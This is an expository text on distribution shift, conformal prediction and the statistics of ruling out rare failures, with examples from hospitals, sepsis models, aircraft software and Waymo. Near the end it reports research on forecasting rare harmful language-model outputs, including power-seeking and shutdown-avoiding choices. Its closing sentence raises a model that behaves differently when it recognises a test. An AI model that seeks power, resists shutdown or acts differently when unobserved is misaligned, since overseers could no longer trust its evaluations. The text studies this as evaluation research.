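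To prove the bound, let $g$ be the predictor with the smallest total error. Whenever $f$ is wrong at the second hospital, either $g$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $R_Q(f)\le R_Q(g)+Q(f\ne g)$. By the definition of $D$, the probability that they disagree is at most $D$ higher there than at the first hospital. At the first hospital they disagree only when one of them is wrong, which has probability at most $R_P(f)+R_P(g)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

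The hospitals can estimate $D$ from images without diagnoses. Ben-David and colleagues also give a bound with the total variation distance in place of $D$, but nobody can estimate that distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. $D$ is easier to estimate because it involves only the events on which two predictors in $\mathcal F$ disagree. Even so, for linear classifiers with 1,600 features, a sampling margin of 5 percentage points requires about 420 million unlabelled images from each hospital. If a large neural network can be trained to tell the two scanners apart, the same network design can probably also represent two predictors that agree on nearly all the old images and disagree on nearly all the new ones. $D$ would then be close to 1 and the bound would be useless.

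We cannot estimate $\lambda$ from unlabeled images, however many we collect, because it depends on $R_Q(g)$, a predictor's error rate on the true diagnoses at the second hospital. In the earlier example of identical images with reversed labels, $D$ is zero but $\lambda$ is 1, and nobody can detect this without labels. Ben-David and colleagues remark that someone with enough labels from the new setting to estimate $\lambda$ accurately would not need to adapt an old classifier.

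In their experiment, they trained classifiers to tell favourable from unfavourable Amazon reviews of one kind of product, such as books, and tested them on reviews of clothing. They treated $\lambda$ as negligible, arguing that one classifier should be able to do well on every product because words of praise are much the same for all of them. This is a reasonable assumption about English, but it does not follow from the bound. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance from clothing reviews was by itself well above one half, the error rate of random guessing, so the bound was too large to be informative. It did rank the products correctly, since classifiers trained on more distant products made more errors.

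### When similar images and unchanged labels are not enough

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows with a simple example that $\lambda$ is still needed under covariate shift, the assumption that the probability of each label for a given input stays the same.

In a medical version of their example, a program scores the crowding of nuclei from 1 to 100, and $\mathcal F$ contains the rules that call an image cancerous above some cut-off. At the first hospital, every score is odd and every image is benign. At the second, every score is even and every image is cancerous. Covariate shift holds because no score occurs at both hospitals, so no score changes its label. The two ranges of scores are almost identical, and $D$ is only 2 points. The rule that calls everything benign is perfect at the first hospital and always wrong at the second. No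 cut-off does well at both, so $\lambda$ is 98 points, and the bound correctly allows an error rate of 100 per cent.

The example is artificial, but a similar problem arises with real images. Two hospitals will almost never produce exactly the same image, so even if we assume that identical images have the same label, labels from one hospital don't help predict labels at the other. They help only if we also assume that similar images have similar labels.

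The paper also proves that, without labels from the new setting, neither covariate shift plus a small $D$ nor covariate shift plus a small $\lambda$ guarantees success for any learning method. Weighting the old cases to resemble the new ones can greatly improve the predictor on one problem and greatly harm it on another, even when the two problems look the same in the available data.

### Repairing a known change in the patients

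Weighting works for prediction sets when the analyst knows exactly how the inputs have changed. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) give each calibration case a weight $w(x)$, which is how common its features are in the new setting divided by how common they are in the old one. The method adds the new case's weight to the total, then sets the threshold at the smallest calibration score for which the calibration cases scoring at or below it hold at least $1-\alpha$ of the total weight. If no score meets this condition, the threshold is infinite.

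The nine errors of the tumour-size estimator, from 0.4 to 6.0 millimetres, illustrate this. Suppose a third of the first hospital's patients are over 70, and two thirds of the second's. An older patient then has a weight of 2 and a younger one a weight of ½. Suppose also that the errors of 1.8, 3.5 and 6.0 millimetres came from older patients and the other six from younger ones, so that the nine weights add up to 9. A new patient over 70 adds 2, which makes the total 11. Errors up to 3.5 millimetres account for 7 of this total, or 64 per cent, and errors up to 6.0 millimetres account for 9, or 82 per cent. The threshold for 80 per cent coverage is therefore 6.0 millimetres, whereas the ordinary method would have used 3.5.

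This works because the weights are proportional to each patient's probability of being the new one if the ten patients were shuffled. If all ten were exchangeable, each would have a probability of 1/10. Here each older patient is four times as likely to be the new one as each younger patient. With these weights, the new score lies above the threshold with probability at most 20 per cent.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wings, repeating the experiment 5,000 times with a target coverage of 90 per cent. Ordinary intervals covered 90.2 per cent of test cases from the same source. When the researchers sampled the test cases so that some conditions became more common, coverage fell to 82.2 per cent, and the correct weights raised it to 90.8 per cent. With these weights, coverage also varied more between repetitions, because unequal weights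 reduce the amount of useful data. By a common formula, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, the nine weighted tumour images are equivalent to only six equally weighted ones.

The researchers knew the correct weights because they had created the shift. A hospital can count its patients over 70, but to weight whole images it would have to estimate the weights from unlabelled data, and the estimates may be poor. If the new scanner produces images unlike any from the old one, no weighting can make the old images represent them. The method also assumes that tumours in older patients are equally hard to measure at both hospitals. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a similar method for label shift, which bases the weights on how much more or less common each label has become. To choose between the methods, the hospital has to know which kind of shift it faces.

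### Coverage without exchangeability

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, allow for changes of an unknown kind. The user gives each of the $n$ calibration cases a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, with more weight on cases that seem likely to resemble the new one. The new case gets a weight of 1. Let $R$ be the list of all $n+1$ scores in order, and $R^{i}$ the list they would form if the new case and case $i$ had changed places. Then coverage is at least

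$$1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde w_i\,d_{TV}(R,R^{i}),\qquad \tilde w_i=\frac{w_i}{1+w_1+\dots+w_n},$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance. By the choice of the threshold, a case picked at random according to the weights has a score above it with probability at most $\alpha$. If the new case could change places with the picked one without affecting any probabilities, the same limit would apply to the new case. Each distance measures how far this is from being true.

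Suppose the hospital has 1,000 calibration images in order of date, wants 90 per cent coverage, and gives each image slightly less weight than the next. The table shows the coverage the theorem guarantees in two situations, both with independent images. In the first, the hospital replaced its scanner 200 images ago, and the images before that may be completely different. In the second, the distribution of images drifts slowly, and its total variation distance from the new image's distribution grows by at most 0.01 percentage points with each image further back.

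| Weights | Scanner replaced 200 images ago | Slow drift |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 10% | 80% |
| 1% less for each step into the past | 77% | 88% |
| 2% less for each step into the past | 88% | 89% |

The weights cannot fall much faster than this, because if each image had over 10 per cent less weight than the next, the new case alone would hold more than a tenth of the total, and every interval at 90 per cent coverage would be infinite. Even when the weights fall by 2 per cent per image, the 1,000 images provide only about as much information as 99 equally weighted ones.

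The theorem concerns the scores, so a change that does not affect the black box's errors does not weaken the guarantee. If the images are exchangeable after all, every distance is zero and the fixed weights do not reduce coverage. Tibshirani and colleagues' weights, by contrast, lose their guarantee if the supposed shift did not happen.

The hospital doesn't know the distances, but Barber and colleagues point out that a rough idea of the likely change, such as slow drift, is enough to choose sensible weights. They add that without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for a case unlike anything in the data. If the hospital replaces its scanner tonight, it will have no images from the new one when the first patient arrives tomorrow, so the theorem guarantees nothing for that patient.

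One study compared ordinary and weighted prediction intervals on records of electricity transfers between two Australian states. At a target of 90 per cent, the ordinary intervals covered 85.2 per cent of cases and the weighted ones 89.0. After the researchers shuffled the records, which makes them exchangeable, the ordinary intervals covered 89.9 per cent, so the loss came from the order of the data. Coverage fell further when the cases came from different places. For the 2020 American presidential election, the researchers calibrated the intervals on 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone and predicted the change in Democratic votes in the other 1,957, where ordinary intervals covered only 74.3 per cent.

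### A guarantee for any distribution

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) proved in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that conformal prediction can be extended to every joint distribution of the cases, however those cases depend on each other. But the valid method differs from one distribution to the next, so the user still has to know something about the distribution to pick the right method.

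The shuffled patients show why. To find the probability that a given patient is the new one, we add up the probabilities of all the orders in which that patient comes last. Exchangeability makes every order equally likely, so we can do this without knowing any of the probabilities. Without exchangeability, we need to know them, at least up to a common factor. The sum is also very long, since with 1,000 calibration cases and one new case, the number of possible orders has 2,571 digits. Prinster and colleagues call the most general case "exceedingly impractical to compute". They derive practical methods for programs that choose which data to collect next, such as one that picks the next experiment to run. People can know how the inputs shift in these cases because the program's selection rule causes the shift.

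### New images without labels, and with a few

A hospital with many new images but no diagnoses for them could calibrate on the classifier's own labels. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) proves that coverage then falls below the target by at most the classifier's loss on old data plus an amount that grows with the size of the shift. The proof assumes that each label stays as common as before, that the images of each label move by no more than a fixed distance, and that a small change in an image changes the classifier's confidence only slightly.

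Their experiments show that this may achieve little under a severe shift. They added heavy artificial noise to images of handwritten digits and aimed for 80 per cent coverage. Sets calibrated on clean images covered 24 per cent. Their best method without new labels reached 53 per cent. A rival method reached 97 per cent, but its sets contained nearly nine of the ten digits on average. Ordinary calibration on noisy images with true labels gave 80 per cent coverage and sets averaging 5.5 digits.

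Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, start from a small labelled sample of the new population. They use one part of the sample to train an "audit" model that predicts where the old classifier will fail, and the rest to calibrate the prediction sets. The guarantee needs no assumption about how the old and new populations differ, because the calibration cases and the future cases both come from the new population.

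Any guarantee for the next case requires an assumption about how that case relates to earlier ones. Even newly labelled cases must be exchangeable with the next ones, though this is easier to defend for two images from the same scanner in the same month than for images from two hospitals. Adaptive conformal inference requires no assumptions about the data, but it needs the true outcomes, and its guarantee covers only the long-run average.

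### Prediction sets during the pandemic

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, measured what happened to prediction sets when COVID-19 disrupted trade. The eight tasks were to fill in details of an order, such as its payment terms, using supply-chain records. Lee trained the predictors on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on half of the records from February to July 2020, and tested them on the other half and on records from after July. Each task had 50 predictors with different random seeds, and the target coverage was 90 per cent. The last column of the table gives the most important feature's share of total feature importance.

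| Detail to predict | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 | Share of top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% | 54% |
| Shipping condition | 93.5% | 21.8% | 51% |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% | 47% |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% | 49% |
| Delivery terms (item) | 95.0% | 83.7% | 29% |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% | 24% |
| Delivery terms (order) | 95.5% | 87.0% | 24% |
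| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | 43% |

Earlier coverage did not predict which tasks would fail. Predictors of payment terms and of shipping points both started with about 91 per cent coverage, but one kept most of it and the other lost nearly all of it. Standard tests for a change in the inputs flagged one on all eight tasks, and the strength of the signal was almost unrelated to the loss of coverage. In the worst cases the prediction sets became smaller as they became less reliable, so a firm that monitored only their size would have thought the predictors were improving.

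The features partly explain this. The predictors of shipping conditions and sales groups relied mainly on the sales document number, and hardly any of these numbers occurred in both the training data and the later data. Anyone who knew what the column meant could have objected to its use beforehand. The predictors of sales offices also relied on the sales organisation handling the order, and many of those organisations also appeared in the later data.

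Lee proposes the top feature's share as a warning sign that needs no later data. Across 16 tasks in nine fields, its rank correlation with the loss of coverage was 0.85. This result is promising but tentative, because Lee chose the 40 per cent warning level after seeing the supply-chain results, and sales offices exceed that level without losing coverage. The sign also worked much less well for neural networks than for boosted decision trees.

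A trial run on 2018 and 2019 data showed coverage losses 6 to 143 times smaller, so a test on an ordinary year would have given a false sense of security. Adaptive conformal inference later restored 48 to 72 percentage points of coverage on the three worst tasks, but when predicting sales groups it did so with sets containing at least 74 per cent of the 459 possible groups.

### Medical systems in use

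The best-known medical case is a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, had sold it to many hospitals, which could run it but not study how it worked. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7 per cent of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert level the team examined, the model flagged 18 per cent of all stays but missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

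Differences between patients may not explain the whole gap, because the result depends heavily on what counts as a successful warning. In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found an AUC of 0.87 using the model's scores from the entire stay, but 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Once doctors suspect sepsis, they order tests and treatments, which enter the record that the model uses. Predicting sepsis from that record is easier, but doctors need the warning before they have recognised the disease.

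A language model can lose accuracy in a similar way when ordinary people supply its inputs. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues gave three language models ten written medical cases, and the models on their own named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. When nearly 1,300 members of the public worked through the cases with a model's help, they named a relevant condition less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked. Users often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the model's reply. The models, among them GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But a high score on complete case descriptions still does not measure how well a model will do with a patient's own account.

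Other systems have done well in use. In a German study that Nora Eisemann and colleagues published in 2025, radiologists examined the mammograms of more than 460,000 women, using a program for some of them. With the program, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not call back more women for further tests. The radiologists chose when to use the program, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised trial, although the researchers adjusted for known differences. The study measured how radiologists and the program work together on the women they screen, which a test of the program on stored images cannot do.

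### Whether old accuracy predicts new accuracy

Single cases like these do not show how large the loss usually is. WILDS, a benchmark published in 2021 by Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues, contains ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals, countries and camera sites. In one dataset, networks trained to recognise tumour tissue on slides from three hospitals were right on 93.2 per cent of held-out images from those hospitals and 70.3 per cent of images from another hospital. The two-hospital experiment with similar slides found a much smaller loss, so even for one task the size of the loss depends on the hospitals and the training.

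The same year, John Miller and colleagues reported a more encouraging pattern in *Accuracy on the Line*. They compared many predictors on old and new data and found that those with higher accuracy on the old data nearly always had higher accuracy on the new. For most of the shifts they studied, the points lay close to a straight line on a suitable scale,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy})+b,$$

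where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent. The re-collected ImageNet images fit this pattern.

Accuracy can fall sharply on new data even when the predictors' old and new accuracies lie close to a line. If the line through the probit-transformed accuracies has slope $a=1$ and intercept $b=-0.5$, a predictor with 97 per cent accuracy on old data has 91.6 per cent on new data, and one with 90 per cent has 78.3. The better predictor stays ahead, but its error rate nearly triples. Finding $a$ and $b$ normally requires testing several predictors on labelled new cases. In 2022 Christina Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate the line from how often pairs of networks agree on unlabelled new cases. This works when the accuracies do lie on a line, but nobody can prove that from the unlabelled cases alone.

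Miller and colleagues reported exceptions to their pattern, including the tissue dataset from WILDS, where old accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy at the new hospital. Damien Teney and colleagues showed in 2022 that on some real datasets the predictors with the highest old accuracy can have the lowest new accuracy, and suggested that earlier studies had missed this by comparing too narrow a range of predictors. In 2025 Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues found that the overall trend can conceal opposite trends within groups of cases. In several standard benchmarks, predictors with higher old accuracy did worse on large groups of new cases, sometimes more than half of the total. Lee notes that the pattern Miller and colleagues reported also did not extend to the coverage of prediction sets in the supply-chain data.

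Someone who relies on the line at the second hospital assumes that the next shift will resemble those in the benchmarks. This is an induction about shifts instead of images, so Hume's question applies again. Norton would ask what fact about the subject makes the line hold. For photographs of everyday objects, a plausible answer is that a network improves mainly by learning shapes that look much the same in any collection. With tissue, a network can also improve by learning one laboratory's stain, which may not help it on slides from another laboratory.

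The induction still has some value, because researchers have tested the regularity many times and know some of the conditions under which it fails. With no other information, it is a fair reason to choose the more accurate of two photograph classifiers, though it gives little support for expecting a particular error rate. For tissue images, the evidence for the regularity was weak from the start.

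The second hospital can avoid most of this uncertainty by having its pathologists label 200 of its own images, chosen at random. If the classifier gets 6 of them wrong, the 95 per cent interval for its error rate there runs from 1.1 to 6.4 per cent, however the two hospitals differ. The hospital would need to repeat the check after any change in its scanner, stains or patients.

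## How many trials it takes to rule out rare failures

The hospital's insurer cares about one catastrophic error, in which the classifier passes an advanced tumour as benign. Suppose none of the 30 errors was of this kind, and next year's images will come from the same source as the test images. The hospital can then calculate how often the error might happen, though it can't rule the error out.

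### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the probability of the catastrophic error on any one image. The chance that $n$ independent images all escape it is $(1-p)^n$. If some value of $p$ would make a clean test less than 5 per cent likely, a clean test rules that value out with 95 per cent confidence. The largest value that remains possible satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

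If a system makes no errors on n independent test cases, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it approximates the one-sided exact binomial limit. After 1,000 images with no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. An insurer who covers 100,000 images a year would have to allow for 300 errors.

The table gives the number of trials needed to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below a given level. The last column assumes that pathologists label 1,000 images a day.

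| Failure rate to rule out | Trials, if none fails | Trials, if one fails | Time for the clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 3 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 8 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 8,200 years |

A classifier has to be far better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true error rate is half the level the hospital wants to rule out, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing the test without an error. At a tenth of that level, the chance is 74 per cent. The count also starts again whenever the developer changes the classifier, even to correct a fault that the test exposed, because the new version is a different predictor.

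### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers met this problem in aircraft control, where the acceptable probability of failure can be as low as one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written in the early 1990s, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to verify this by testing. A system that just meets the target fails on average once in ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. A tester running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. By the rule of three, the copies would have to run for about 340 years without a failure to show that the system met the target.

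Butler and Finelli also examined three ways to shorten the test. One was to extrapolate from debugging data. They took published data on six programs whose failure rates fell as programmers removed bugs one by one, and extended the trend until each program would be reliable enough. One program would need 23 bugs removed, and finding the last would take 340,000 years because a bug that rare almost never causes a failure. The figures for the other five ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

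Running the tests faster helps only if the system receives its inputs slowly in normal use. A program that makes one decision a day could meet the target after 1.3 years of testing at ten cases a second. A flight control system already handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that rate would save no time. The hospital's classifier receives its inputs slowly enough that a computer could run it on a year's tissue images in a few hours, but a pathologist would still have to check whether each answer is right.

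Engineers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by vote. If two versions each fail on one input in 100,000, and do so independently, they fail together on one in ten billion. A tester could establish each version's rate by running it on 300,000 inputs without a failure. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can verify that the failures are independent at such low rates, and that experiments with separately written programs gave reason to doubt it.

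Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993, partly by a Bayesian argument. Someone who initially considers all failure rates equally plausible, and then sees a system run for some time without failing, should give it only an even chance of running that long again without failing. For such a person, after 1,000 images without an error, the chance of no errors in the next 1,000 is about 50 per cent. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood therefore describes the levels of reliability that anyone can claim on scientific grounds as relatively modest.

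### Driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same formula to road deaths. They started from the American rate in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death before anyone could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

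The required distance rises to about 435 million miles if there is one death during testing, and to 1.6 billion if there are ten. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles if the cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, and about 96 people would die. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) compares estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo, which ranged from 5 to 30 billion miles for showing various degrees of improvement on human drivers. All three used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The paper proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes.

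The newest large record comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. On 24 September 2026 it reported that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. The table compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are approximate, calculated from the published rates and percentages. The figure for deaths uses the 2013 national rate.

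| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | 1,020 | 180 | 82% |
| Crashes in which an airbag opened | 440 | 80 | 82% |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Deaths | 3 | not reported separately | not known |

These numbers are enough to compare Waymo with human drivers on injuries, at least on the streets where Waymo drives. Three serious crashes is a small count, but the upper end of the exact 95 per cent interval for the expected number is only about 9, which is still 85 per cent below the human figure. But Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles to test for a difference in deaths. A driver no safer than average would have about a 5 per cent chance of covering this distance without a death, so even a perfect record would be only borderline evidence of greater safety.

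The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven little, and none of the five areas gets much snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have pointed out that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so the data do not show how Waymo compares with a sober and attentive driver. The miles also come from many versions of the software. As with the supplier's monthly classifiers, the record of older versions supports a claim about the newest only if the updates have not made the software worse.

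The company did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that the American road safety regulator requires. Outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculations.

### Ways to manage with fewer trials

A tester who has other evidence about a system can combine it with the test. Littlewood, the safety engineer Peter Bishop and others developed a cautious way of doing this, known as conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian must state a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people can do honestly. Here the engineer states only one belief, for instance that she is 90 per cent sure the rate is below some low level $p_0$. The method then assumes the least favourable set of probabilities that agrees with this belief. To find the confidence that the rate is no higher than a target $p_1$, it puts her 90 per cent at $p_0$ exactly and the remaining 10 per cent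 just above $p_1$. With $\theta$ for her initial confidence, $n$ clean trials raise the confidence in the target to at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-p_0)^n}{\theta(1-p_0)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p_1)^n}.$$

If she is 90 per cent sure that the classifier's rate of catastrophic errors is below 1 in 100,000, she needs about 750 clean images to be 95 per cent confident that it is below 1 in 1,000, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. For a target of one in a million, with a correspondingly stronger initial belief, she needs about 750,000 clean images, and 1,000 would raise her confidence only from 90 to 90.01 per cent. At very low failure rates, nearly all her confidence has to come from the earlier evidence, and if she has misjudged it, testing can do little to reveal the mistake.

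Another approach is to count a more frequent event that precedes the failure. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. By RAND's graph, a million miles would be enough to show that driverless cars crash no more often than human drivers, and 100 cars could cover that in a year. Bishop argued that seat belts and airbags would still keep most crashes from killing anyone.

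This assumes that a driverless car's crashes are no deadlier than other crashes, but severity can differ. In Waymo's data, less than 2 per cent of its injury crashes were serious, compared with about 6 per cent of those expected of human drivers. Another driverless car's crashes could be more severe. A car that brakes perfectly in traffic but fails to detect people lying in the road might crash less often than human drivers yet kill more people.

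Testers can also focus on the cases where failures are most likely. Suppose the pathologists are sure that the classifier could pass an advanced tumour as benign only in a rare type of tissue, which makes up 1 in 1,000 images. If it makes no such error on 3,000 images of that tissue, its error rate there is below 1 in 1,000, and its overall rate is below one in a million. The hospital needs only 3,000 images instead of about 3 million, but it has to rely on the pathologists' claim that the other tissue is safe, because checking that claim would itself take about 3 million images.

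Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging for the kinds of crash that kill people now, but they cannot reveal a kind that only a driverless car would have.

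Testers may instead search for failures by deliberately changing the inputs until something goes wrong. Finding a failure proves that it is possible, but does not show how often it will happen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that such a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice. It can also miss important ones by varying the wrong part of the input or stopping too early, so an unsuccessful search does not measure the risk.

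### Forecasting from the tail

A language model generates its words partly at random, so a developer can also calculate the probability of a given answer even if the model never gave it. A harmful answer with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly not appear in a test of 1,000 answers, but the developer can still calculate its probability and see which queries make it more likely. Jones and colleagues used these probabilities to forecast failures that had not yet occurred.

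They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one query in $n$ exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries gives estimates of $Q(100)$ and, roughly, $Q(1{,}000)$, but people may send the model 100,000 queries or more. To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each probability $q$ into the score $-\ln(-\ln q)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, implies that for many distributions the high scores follow a straight line,

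$$\ln\frac1n = a\,\psi(n)+b,\qquad\text{where}\quad \psi(n)=-\ln\big(-\ln Q(n)\big).$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line.

Suppose that $Q(100)$ is about one in 9 million and $Q(1{,}000)$ about one in 3,000. Their natural logarithms are about $-16$ and $-8$, so the logarithm halves when the number of queries grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, $Q(10{,}000)$ is $e^{-4}$, or about 2 per cent, and $Q(100{,}000)$ is $e^{-2}$, or about 14 per cent. A developer who saw no harmful answer in the test should then expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce a harmful answer about one time in seven.

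In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very inaccurate. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. The simpler method underestimated the danger in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the tail method.

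Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one fixed sentence. In a smaller but more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to 10,000 queries and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, the method correctly forecast whether any query would produce the keyword more than half the time. The researchers also asked a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, while varying the standing instructions that a business might give it. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where none of the tested instructions had made the bad choice the more likely one.

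The experiments also showed that the total risk can be high even when the risk from each query is tiny. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent.

These results are useful for setting priorities but too rough to replace a guarantee. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts on at most about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, whereas popular models answer billions a day. The test queries and the later ones also came from the same source, while real attackers adapt to the model. The method mainly assumes that the line continues beyond the data. If one query in a million belongs to a separate kind that always succeeds, a test of 1,000 queries will probably include none of them, and the ten highest scores will not show that they exist.

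### Failures that are rare in tests but common in use

A failure can also be rare in the tests merely because its cause is rare there. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a car whose developers seldom test it in snow and whose owner lives in a snowy region. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of test cases with the troublesome condition, $\delta$ its share in use, and $L$ the difference it makes to the average loss. For any way of estimating the risk in use from $m$ random test cases, there is a system for which the expected error of the estimate is at least

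$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m .$$

Suppose it snows on one test trip in 10,000 and on one in five of the owner's trips. Compare two cars that never fail on dry roads. One never fails in snow either, while the other always does, so $L=1$. After 1,000 test trips, Srivastava's bound is 4.5 percentage points. There is a 90 per cent chance that none of the test trips has snow, in which case the two cars have identical records. Their failure rates in use are 0 and 20 per cent, so any estimate from that record must be wrong by at least 10 points on average over the two cars. Multiplying these 10 points by the 90 per cent chance gives a lower limit of 9 points on the average error, so Srivastava's bound is correct but not the tightest possible.

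The bound is a worst-case result from a single-author preprint of February 2026. It proves that an estimate can fail badly for one of two possible cars, but it does not show how often real systems have such a weakness.

Adding random trips is slow. By the rule of three, the developers would need 30,000 of them for a 95 per cent chance of encountering snow at least once. If they suspect that snow matters, they can test in snow deliberately, and 300 such trips without a failure would show that the failure rate there is below about 1 per cent. For a language model that recognises tests, the condition that causes failures may be the absence of a test, and then only checks of its real work can cover those cases.
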